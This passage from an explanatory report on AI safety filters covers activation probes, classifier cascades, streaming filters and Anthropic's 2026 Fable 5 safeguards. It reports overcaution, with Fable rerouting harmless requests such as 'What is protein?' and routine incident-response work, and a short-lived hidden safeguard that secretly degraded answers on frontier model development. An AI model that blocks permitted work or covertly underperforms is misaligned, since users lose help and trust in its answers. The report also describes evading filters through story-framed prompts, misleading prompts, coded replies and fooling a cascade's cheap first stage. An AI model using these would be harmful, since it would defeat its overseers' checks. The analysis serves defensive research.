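Training the probe has to solve a problem similar to the one that misled HaloGuard 2.0. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards giving harmless text a 0.5 probability of harm.

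Lenin and colleagues dealt with this by marking where the harm starts. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most suspicious tokens the most weight in the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ *w*ₜ × error(label, σ(z̄ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The denominator sums over all positions *s*, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

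In a simplified example, an exchange has only three positions, which the probe scores −3, −3 and 3. The weights are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give low scores at first and a high score at the end, and the loss is only 0.06. With equal weights it would be 2.05, because the low scores on the harmless opening would count as errors. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a mistake, and the weighting raises the loss to 3.03, from 1.05 with equal weights. This larger loss makes sense for a filter that can stop a reply at any token, because one confident mistake is enough to block a harmless answer.

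The weighting lets a probe delay flagging an exchange without penalty until evidence appears, but it doesn't prevent the probe from flagging earlier. Activations carry information about the prompt as well as the reply, so a probe could still learn to base its score on the prompt.

### Why probes cost almost nothing

A probe adds little computation because it only multiplies and adds activations that the language model already computes to write the reply. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. A probe can also score each token as the model produces it, without waiting for a separate classifier to process it.

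Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges by people whose attempts had not been used to train the classifiers. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The averaging, the weighted loss and the use of every layer of the model each improved the result. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The attacks were also fixed, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

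Much of this design came from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who tested simpler probes on prompts alone. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. They also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, which required more compute than a probe but performed about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

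A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each model. The developer also needs access to those activations, and a company normally doesn't have it when it uses somebody else's model through an online service.

### Long inputs and disguised requests

Google DeepMind also uses probes in public versions of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested them on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks and found that simple designs failed on very long inputs. One linear probe averaged its score over the whole prompt. It missed 99% of harmful requests hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because averaging diluted the signal.

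Scoring each text by the highest point of a running average cut the misses to 1.7%. But a long text has many chances to produce a high score, and this probe wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that scores ten tokens at a time, gives more weight to the informative ones, and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, even though its training examples were all short.

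Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than filters that read text, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal state. The Gemini results support this only in part. On a set of known jailbreaks, the chosen probe missed 2.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model instructed to classify the text. When the request was worked into a story, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only prompts and leave probes for replies to future work.

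### Cheap checks first

Since probes and language models make different mistakes at very different prices, developers often combine them in a cascade, where a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. The average cost is

cost = *C*₁ + *e* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the cheap and the expensive classifier, and *e* is the share of traffic that the system escalates from one to the other.

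Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable, because they lead to a closer check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues initially tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers, in which the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that. Replacing the first classifier with a probe reduces the first stage's compute, *C*₁, to almost zero. In the final system the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the original cascade's.

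That final system was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score is high enough, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that marks the exchange as mildly suspicious. Averaging works well here because the two tend to be wrong about different exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the two text-reading classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data.

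During a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. For every 100,000 queries, it escalated about 5,500 and flagged 50, so more than 99% of the escalated queries were not flagged. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours of red-teaming and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the earlier pair of filters.

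| System | Serious failures | Red-teaming queries | Relative computation | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter and reply-only filter | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The evidence for greater robustness is again thin for any single system. If the final system were no harder to break than the earlier pair, a split as favourable as 1 against 13 would still occur about 15% of the time. The three systems that read whole exchanges together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the earlier pair, a result that good would occur only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is better evidence that reading whole exchanges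 improves robustness, but the comparison is rough because, between the tests, Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions, changed the payments and started giving testers sample questions with the marking criteria.

The bounty programmes also missed some universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers. Expert testers outside the programmes found them, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

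The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured for the original system to 0.05%. From the 0.073% for the version of that system in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker could bypass the second classifier in a cascade by making the lightweight first one confident that an exchange is harmless. A low threshold for escalation makes this harder. In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one that the system flags.

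Gemini's developers tested a different rule with two thresholds. The probe clears a prompt when its score is very low and flags it when the score is very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Letting the probe flag prompts by itself saves money on obvious attacks, but the language model can't correct the probe when it gives a harmless prompt a very high score.

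Anthropic used the same layout for later models. In June 2026, SC Media reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 consist of a check on the model's activations and a classifier that makes the final decision on whatever the check flags.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

A developer can also reuse the model's processing of a conversation by asking the model how safe the conversation is. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra computation is for the instruction and a brief answer. The answer gives the kind of harm that may be involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused.

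On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much harm both missed.

The chatbot itself does the assessing, so it avoids the gap in ability that weakens small filters. But unlike a filter that sees only the reply, it is exposed to the prompt. A 1% false positive rate would also be far too high for blocking. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic uses the assessments only to find conversations for further investigation, and leaves blocking to its real-time filters.

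### Keeping a reply-only filter as well

Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could run alongside a reply-only filter, but for simplicity they tested it without one. The argument for using both is that they have different weaknesses. The exchange classifier is vulnerable to misleading prompts, and the reply-only filter to coded replies.

The table uses invented miss rates to show what the combination could add if either filter can block a reply and their errors are independent:

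| Kind of attack | Exchange classifier misses | Reply-only filter misses | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt, plain reply | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Prompt that misleads the classifier, plain reply | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Coded reply with the key in the prompt | 10% | 100% | 10% |

The second filter is most valuable in the middle row. Brown and colleagues attacked evaluators that read both the prompt and the reply, which shows that this case is realistic. In the last row, the reply-only filter adds nothing. An attacker could combine the two methods, but would need a prompt that both misleads the classifier and gets the model to write a useful answer in code.

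The errors won't be fully independent, especially if a developer trains both filters on the same examples, so the real gain would be smaller than in the table. The second filter would also add false alarms by blocking some replies that the exchange classifier had correctly passed, such as the answer to the nurse's question about an overdose. To keep the total number of refusals the same, the developer would have to raise the threshold of at least one filter, which would then miss more.

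To avoid these false alarms, the reply-only filter could send a flagged reply to the exchange classifier for a final decision instead of blocking it. The nurse would then get her answer. But a prompt that misleads the exchange classifier would work again, because that classifier could overrule the reply-only filter, which doesn't see the prompt.

Probes take little compute, but they can't insulate the filter from the prompt, because the activations at every token of the reply depend on it. A developer who wants that insulation has to run a separate model that reads only the replies. Running even the smaller of Anthropic's two exchange classifiers on all traffic would take about six times as much compute as the whole cascade with a probe. A reply-only filter of the same size would take less compute than that classifier, because prompts make up most of the text that a chatbot processes.

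It is probably best to let a reply-only filter block text by itself only when the text is harmful whatever the user asked, such as a leaked password or detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The exchange classifier can decide cases like overdoses, translations and side gates, where the right verdict depends on who is asking and why.

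## How can a filter judge a reply that is still being written?

An output filter judges most reliably when it has the whole reply, but users expect to see text almost at once. A chatbot that writes 40 tokens per second needs four seconds for a reply of 160 tokens. The developer can either make the user wait four seconds or have the filter judge an incomplete reply.

### Four arrangements

The table compares the options for that 160-token reply, assuming each check takes 36 milliseconds and the short buffer holds ten tokens.

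| Arrangement | Wait for the first words | Harmful text the user can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the whole reply until the filter has checked it | about 4 seconds | None, if the filter catches it |
| Hold back a short buffer | about 0.3 seconds | None, if the filter catches it before it leaves the buffer |
| Show each token, score it and stop at a flag | almost none | Everything from the start of the harm to the stop |
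| Show the text, check it later and retract it | almost none | Everything sent before the flag, until the software removes it |

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks a reply one sentence at a time while the chatbot writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. In simulated replies of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, pausing the chatbot for every check added 576 milliseconds to the total time. Checking in parallel added only 36 milliseconds for chatbots that write up to 160 tokens per second, because at those speeds each ten-token chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens per second, it added 102.5 milliseconds. Holding the whole reply for one check also added 36 milliseconds, but this figure leaves out the seconds the user waits before seeing any text.

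Microsoft's *Content streaming*, part of the manual for its Azure service, offers developers two modes. By default, the service collects text, checks it and releases it in chunks. In the asynchronous mode, it sends each token immediately and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops. Microsoft guarantees that the violation will be signalled within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text. Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools or creative writing assistants.

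The asynchronous service reports which characters each verdict covers, but the developer's own software has to remove flagged text from the user's screen. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song, and the filter flags a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters that the service has already sent.

Any customer can now choose the faster mode, which an older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*, describes as a preview for approved customers. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for people building AI applications, covers the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. Users reported that switching to the faster, asynchronous filter solved the problem.

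Amazon's cloud service also checks text before sending it by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the more accurate of the service's two modes. The default interval between checks is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), which is eight or nine words and often less than a sentence.

Even a buffered reply can go out unchecked if the filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that when the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The developer can find out only by looking for an error message in the response.

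### Why half a reply is hard to judge

The start of a reply often fits both a harmless and a harmful ending. "Nobody in this building can" might continue with "stand you, Alex" or with "park in the courtyard overnight". Lenin and colleagues describe a reply that begins with what someone would first need in order to synthesise a compound. It could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

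A streaming filter can therefore make two mistakes that a filter with the whole reply can't. It can stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or recognise a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming filters often block too much sensitive but harmless material and are less reliable against jailbreaks because they can't see the rest of the reply.

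Frequent checks also create more opportunities for a false alarm. Tests of streaming filters, such as those in *NExT-Guard* (2026), usually count a reply as flagged if the filter fires at any point. Suppose a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token. The chance of at least one in a harmless reply of 300 tokens would be

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

A filter that is wrong about one token tends to be wrong about its neighbours, so the true figure would be lower. But the effect still shows up in tests. Yu and colleagues took a guard model designed for complete replies, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, and ran it after every sentence. On their own dataset, where the replies include the model's reasoning, it had an F1 of 95.3 on complete replies, but when it read them sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. A version designed for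 streaming flagged 13%.

### Marking where the harm begins

A developer training a streaming filter needs to know when a reply becomes harmful as well as whether it does. Lenin and colleagues define the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Bullying does lasting damage, so please keep this on the stage. Nobody in this building can stand you, Alex." The onset is the *N* of "Nobody". If a reply opens with a refusal but then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts.

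If *o* is the token that contains the onset, the onset turns one label for the whole reply into a label for every token:

label at token *t* = safe if *t* < *o*, unsafe if *t* ≥ *o*

Marking the onset by hand is slow, and people often disagree about the exact token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese team behind the Qwen language models, describes an automatic method for its streaming filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream. It starts from replies already labelled harmful:

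1. Cut the reply after each token, which gives a series of prefixes.
2. Have several language models write continuations of each prefix, and have a guard model judge the completed texts. The prefix is suspicious if at least 85% of them are unsafe or "controversial", a label for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting.
3. Have a large language model judge the prefix alone, without guessing what comes next.
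4. Take the first token at which both tests indicate harm as the onset. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole reply.

The third step is necessary because language models sometimes turn a harmless opening into something harmful. Suppose nine out of ten continuations of "Nobody in this building can stand" were insults. The prefix would pass the 85% test, but the judge might still label it safe because it doesn't yet insult anyone in particular. Once the text reached "you, Alex", both tests would probably give the same result.

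Lenin and colleagues avoided this guesswork in the second, corrective training set for HaloGuard 2.0. For replies that turn harmful partway through, a language model wrote the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the harm begins where they join. In the larger first set, the starting points are estimates. A judge model quoted the first harmful passage, and a program located the quotation in the reply. The researchers left a reply out of the training calculation if two judges disagreed about it.

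Qwen's method marks the token at which the text so far becomes recognisably harmful, which in the message to Alex is probably "you", while HaloGuard's marks the start of the harmful passage, "Nobody", before a reader could know where the sentence is going. Training on the earlier point should lead a filter to stop replies sooner, but it would probably also cause some false alarms.

Most tokens in a reply are far from the onset and easy to label, so Lenin and colleagues weighted errors within 16 tokens of the onset five times as heavily as other errors in the first round of training and three times as heavily in the second. In a 200-token reply with the onset in the middle, those 33 tokens make up 16.5% of the text, but triple weighting raises their share of the total weight to 37% (99 of 266 units).

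Yu and colleagues worked with sentences instead of tokens, and trained their filter on partial replies as well as complete ones. They chose many of the harmful examples from around the first unsafe sentence. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the filter caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 61% when they trained it only on complete replies.

### When to stop the reply

A streaming filter produces a score at every token, and the developer needs a rule for turning those scores into a decision. With a single threshold, one odd word can end a harmless reply. Averaging over many tokens, as Anthropic's activation probes do, smooths out such spikes but can dilute a very short harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues combine two conditions. If *p*ₜ is the estimated probability at token *t* that the reply so far is unsafe, HaloGuard 2.0 flags the reply at the first token where

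*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70

Here is the rule applied to an invented reply that becomes harmful at token 5:

| Token | Score | What the rule does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.90 | Continue: below 0.975, and the score before it was low |
| 4 | 0.22 | Continue |
| 5 (onset) | 0.41 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.74 | Continue: the score before it was below 0.70 |
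| 7 | 0.71 | Stop: two scores in a row of at least 0.70 |

The rule lets the reply continue after the lone spike of 0.90 at token 3 but stops it after two lower scores in a row. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the reply at token 3, before it contained anything harmful, and one of 0.975 would never have stopped it.

The second condition comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which requires two suspicious tokens in a row before it flags anything. Lenin and colleagues added the first condition so that the filter could catch a one-word answer, such as a "yes" to the stalker's question about the side gate. HaloGuard's multilingual version flags a reply only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

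The researchers chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations on the same six benchmarks they later reported. This inflated the reported average F1 only slightly. When they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, it was 83.3 instead of 83.6.

### Keeping up with the chatbot

Lenin and colleagues report that checking each token takes 0.37 milliseconds of computing time per reply when one Nvidia H100 chip checks 64 replies at once. The chip takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one token from each of the 64 replies, and the 0.37 figure is that time divided by 64. Each reply still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score, so the filter can handle about 42 tokens per second in each reply.

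HaloGuard 2.0 scores one token while the chatbot writes the next, so it causes no delay as long as scoring a token takes less time than writing one. A faster chatbot would have to wait for the filter or show text that the filter hadn't scored yet. Checking a single reply takes 22.2 milliseconds per token, and most of that time goes on starting operations on the chip. Lenin and colleagues expect that a standard optimisation they did not use would shorten it considerably.

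The time per token stays nearly constant as the reply grows, because the filter keeps its earlier calculations. A filter that starts again at each check does much more work. The Qwen team simulated this by sending the whole reply so far to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 tokens. For a 320-token reply, the guard would process 1,760 tokens (32 + 64 + … + 320), five and a half times the reply's length. *PGuard* (2026) avoids this separate processing by computing its scores from the chatbot's internal state, as activation probes do. It can pass whatever it flags to a slower guard.

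### Accuracy and timing

The two types of Qwen3Guard show what streaming costs in accuracy, since the same team built both on the same family of language models. These are their average F1 scores on the six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used:

| Size of guard | Reads the complete reply | Judges while streaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 81.3 | 78.8 |
| 4 billion parameters | 83.6 | 81.0 |
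| 8 billion parameters | 83.6 | 80.4 |

The loss is about three points here, and the Qwen team reports a loss of around two across all its tests. That is modest in exchange for being able to stop a reply early.

HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages 83.6 across six benchmarks while streaming, level with the best guards that read the complete reply. But its corrective training data targeted mistakes on these same benchmarks, and how it compares with other guards varies widely by benchmark. It scores 81.7 on SafeRLHF, where the best Qwen guard scores 70.5, but 71.9 on WildGuardTest, where the larger complete-reply Qwen guard scores 78.9. Across all six, it misses 19.5% of harmful replies and flags 14.3% of safe ones.

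An F1 score of this kind is the same whether the filter flags a reply at the first harmful word or at the end. To measure timing, the Qwen team had annotators mark the first sentence in which a reply became unsafe or controversial. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86% of 813 replies. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the filter detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 cases. Both figures are probably a little high, because the team discarded replies on which the annotators disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest.

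Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences, on average over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. They count sentences from the start of the reply, not from where the harm begins. A filter that flagged every reply to an alarming question at the first word would therefore get a perfect score for speed, even if the harm came much later. SentGuard also receives the question as input, but it can't rely on the question alone, since it wrongly flagged only 4.5% of safe replies on WildGuardTest, which includes many alarming prompts.

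The filter that is best at catching harm early may not be the best overall. In one round of experiments, averaging the retrained HaloGuard 2.0 with the original lowered detection of harm that begins partway through a reply by about five percentage points for every point of F1 gained. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a developer who cares more about stopping harm early could give the retrained model more weight. That choice would look like a mistake on the usual benchmarks, even for a product where late-starting harm is the main danger.

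### Text that has already reached the screen

Even a correct flag comes after some of the harm. In the invented series, the onset is at token 5 and the stop at token 7, so a chatbot that shows every token immediately has already displayed three harmful ones. If *s* is the token at which the filter fires and the system always holds back the latest *B* tokens, then the number of harmful tokens that the user sees is

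max(0, *s* − *o* + 1 − *B*)

Without a buffer this gives three, and with a buffer of three tokens it gives zero. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer to developers who can't tolerate any leak on the most severe subjects. The buffer delays the display by *B* divided by the chatbot's speed, so holding back 20 tokens at 40 tokens per second adds half a second. The user waits only at the start, because the text then appears at its normal speed.

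The Qwen timing results suggest that holding back a sentence or two would keep most of the harmful text that such a filter detects from reaching the user. This buffer can't stop a harmful reply that the filter never flags. It also can't take back an early passage whose purpose becomes clear only several paragraphs later, such as a harmless-looking list of materials for a dangerous procedure.

How much a leak matters depends on the kind of harm. Three tokens from a long set of weapon-making instructions are useless to an attacker, but a single sentence can hurt a user who is thinking about suicide. Alex's former flatmate also needs only one sentence to send, and removing it from the screen doesn't help if he has already copied it.

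## Which filters do consumer chatbots run in 2026, and what does the user notice?

When a filter stops a reply, some products show an error, some pause, and some pass the question to another model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about Claude and ChatGPT to show which checks run and what happens when one is triggered. Other companies' documents often leave this out. Microsoft's Azure manuals describe filters for developers, but its Copilot app may use different ones. Google DeepMind has confirmed that Gemini uses activation probes, but its paper covers their accuracy, not what app users see.

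### Claude: a check on every request

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable has the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic uses on all its recent frontier models. It also has new ones for four subjects:

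- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in order to train another model on them;
- frontier LLM development, which means building other leading language models.

If one of these classifiers blocks a request, the Claude app notifies the user and answers with an Opus model, which is less capable. Anthropic currently sends biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Each answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The Opus models have their own filters, which may also block the request.

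After a block, the app stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not work for long, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and the filters check all of it. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they reword it or choose another model.

Developers who build on Claude get more detail, because the refusal code sent to their software includes a category. Anthropic lists the categories as cybersecurity, biology, competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other policy areas. Fallback is optional for these developers. If it is on and a classifier stops a streamed reply midway, the second model continues from the text already sent, so a reader may get an answer that Fable began and Opus finished. For about an hour afterwards, the system tries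 to send later messages in that conversation straight to the second model, even if they are harmless.

Anthropic tells the user that a filter fired and tells developers which subject it concerned, but the refusal doesn't include the score, the threshold or the stage. If the block comes before the first word of the reply, something in the prompt or the rest of the context must have caused it, because no reply exists yet. A block midway may come from the reply alone or from the reply and the prompt together.

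### The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and warned in its launch post that the model's filters were stricter than it wanted and would sometimes flag harmless requests. It had chosen broad filters so it could release the model sooner, and it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, then the newest Opus model.

Users soon found ordinary requests that triggered Fable's filters. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist who asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch was moved to Opus. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus. Even Andrej Karpathy, an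 AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the filters "a little too trigger-happy".

Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that triggered a fallback was probably much lower than 5%. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per request. How often users met the filter also depended heavily on what they used Fable for. A biologist would have met it constantly, while someone editing essays might never have seen it.

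The 5% figure counts justified fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false positive rate either. Anthropic had decided to block, for the time being, many of the harmless requests that Fable passed to Opus. Whether the fallback for "What is protein?" was a mistake depends on which standard applies, Anthropic's eventual aim or the very broad rule it had adopted for the launch.

### Answers altered without notice

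Fable's safeguard for frontier LLM development worked differently at first, letting the model answer but making the answer worse without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card and later replaced the passage. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a blog post by Simon Willison (2026), quotes the original passage.

According to that passage, the safeguard targeted requests such as building the systems that train a large language model, spreading that training across many computers, or designing the specialised chips for it. Anthropic named three ways of weakening the answer:

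- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding a "steering vector", a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning a small part of the model, so that a slightly different version answers.

All three act on the language model, the middle stage of the chain. The reply still appeared under Fable's name, with no refusal and no code for software to detect. An output filter would not have caught it either, since a mediocre answer about chip design breaks no policy.

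Press accounts described the target in different ways. Goldman's Fortune report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026), called it a limit on using Fable for AI research. The original wording was narrower, covering the development of frontier language models, and expressly contrasted this hidden safeguard with the visible ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A researcher using AI to study cancer might well have triggered the biology filter, which was visible to users.

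Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000 if traffic means requests, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This is separate from the 5% of sessions with a visible fallback. The affected organisations would have seen a higher rate than 0.03%. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered around 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). AI companies probably send far more than average, which would make their share lower.

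Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up AI development, and other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore the ban.

Both critics and people who usually support Anthropic's safety work reacted fiercely. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote of "secret sabotage" and argued that the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

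Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. On June 11 it rewrote the system card passage, which no longer gives a share of traffic. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

After the episode, Anthropic changed the notice and the action, but it still restricts help with frontier LLM development. Willison wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

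### How Anthropic retrained the filters

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone.

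In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that its tests showed several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier anyway, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Fable returned on July 1.

The post explains why Anthropic blocks requests that it believes are probably harmless. Anthropic sets the blocking threshold well below the point where real danger begins and calls the gap a safety margin. Suppose that harmful requests score at least 0.8 and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2, a request that would normally score 0.6 gets through, but that request was probably harmless. A request that would normally score 0.9 still scores 0.7 and is blocked.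 A better jailbreak could lower scores by more than the margin, so widening the margin makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. The drawback is that the requests inside the margin come from honest users, and the filter blocks those too.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
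| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by attacking it with permission, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

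By this standard, the incident response work that Lee saw rerouted in June was a false positive. A hired tester and a criminal may send the same request to break into a server, and the filter can't determine from the text whether the owner agreed. Anthropic therefore runs access programmes in which it vets security and life-science professionals and then relaxes the filters for them.

Anthropic revised the biology classifier next. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), it acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. After taking advice from experts, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with coursework. Requests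 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

On September 1, Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filter. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often could not do, but the filter still redirects requests to write exploits or test a system by attacking it.

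These percentages measure different things. The 85% in August was a fall in all biology-related fallbacks during testing. In September, Anthropic gave the same figure for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The 60% fall reflects both better accuracy and a change of policy, since a filter that stops blocking a kind of task intervenes less even if its accuracy stays the same. Part of that fall may also have reversed the rise in false alarms after the July change, because Anthropic compares the new filter with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". However, Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and the filters are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5.

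Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### ChatGPT: pausing the answer to check it

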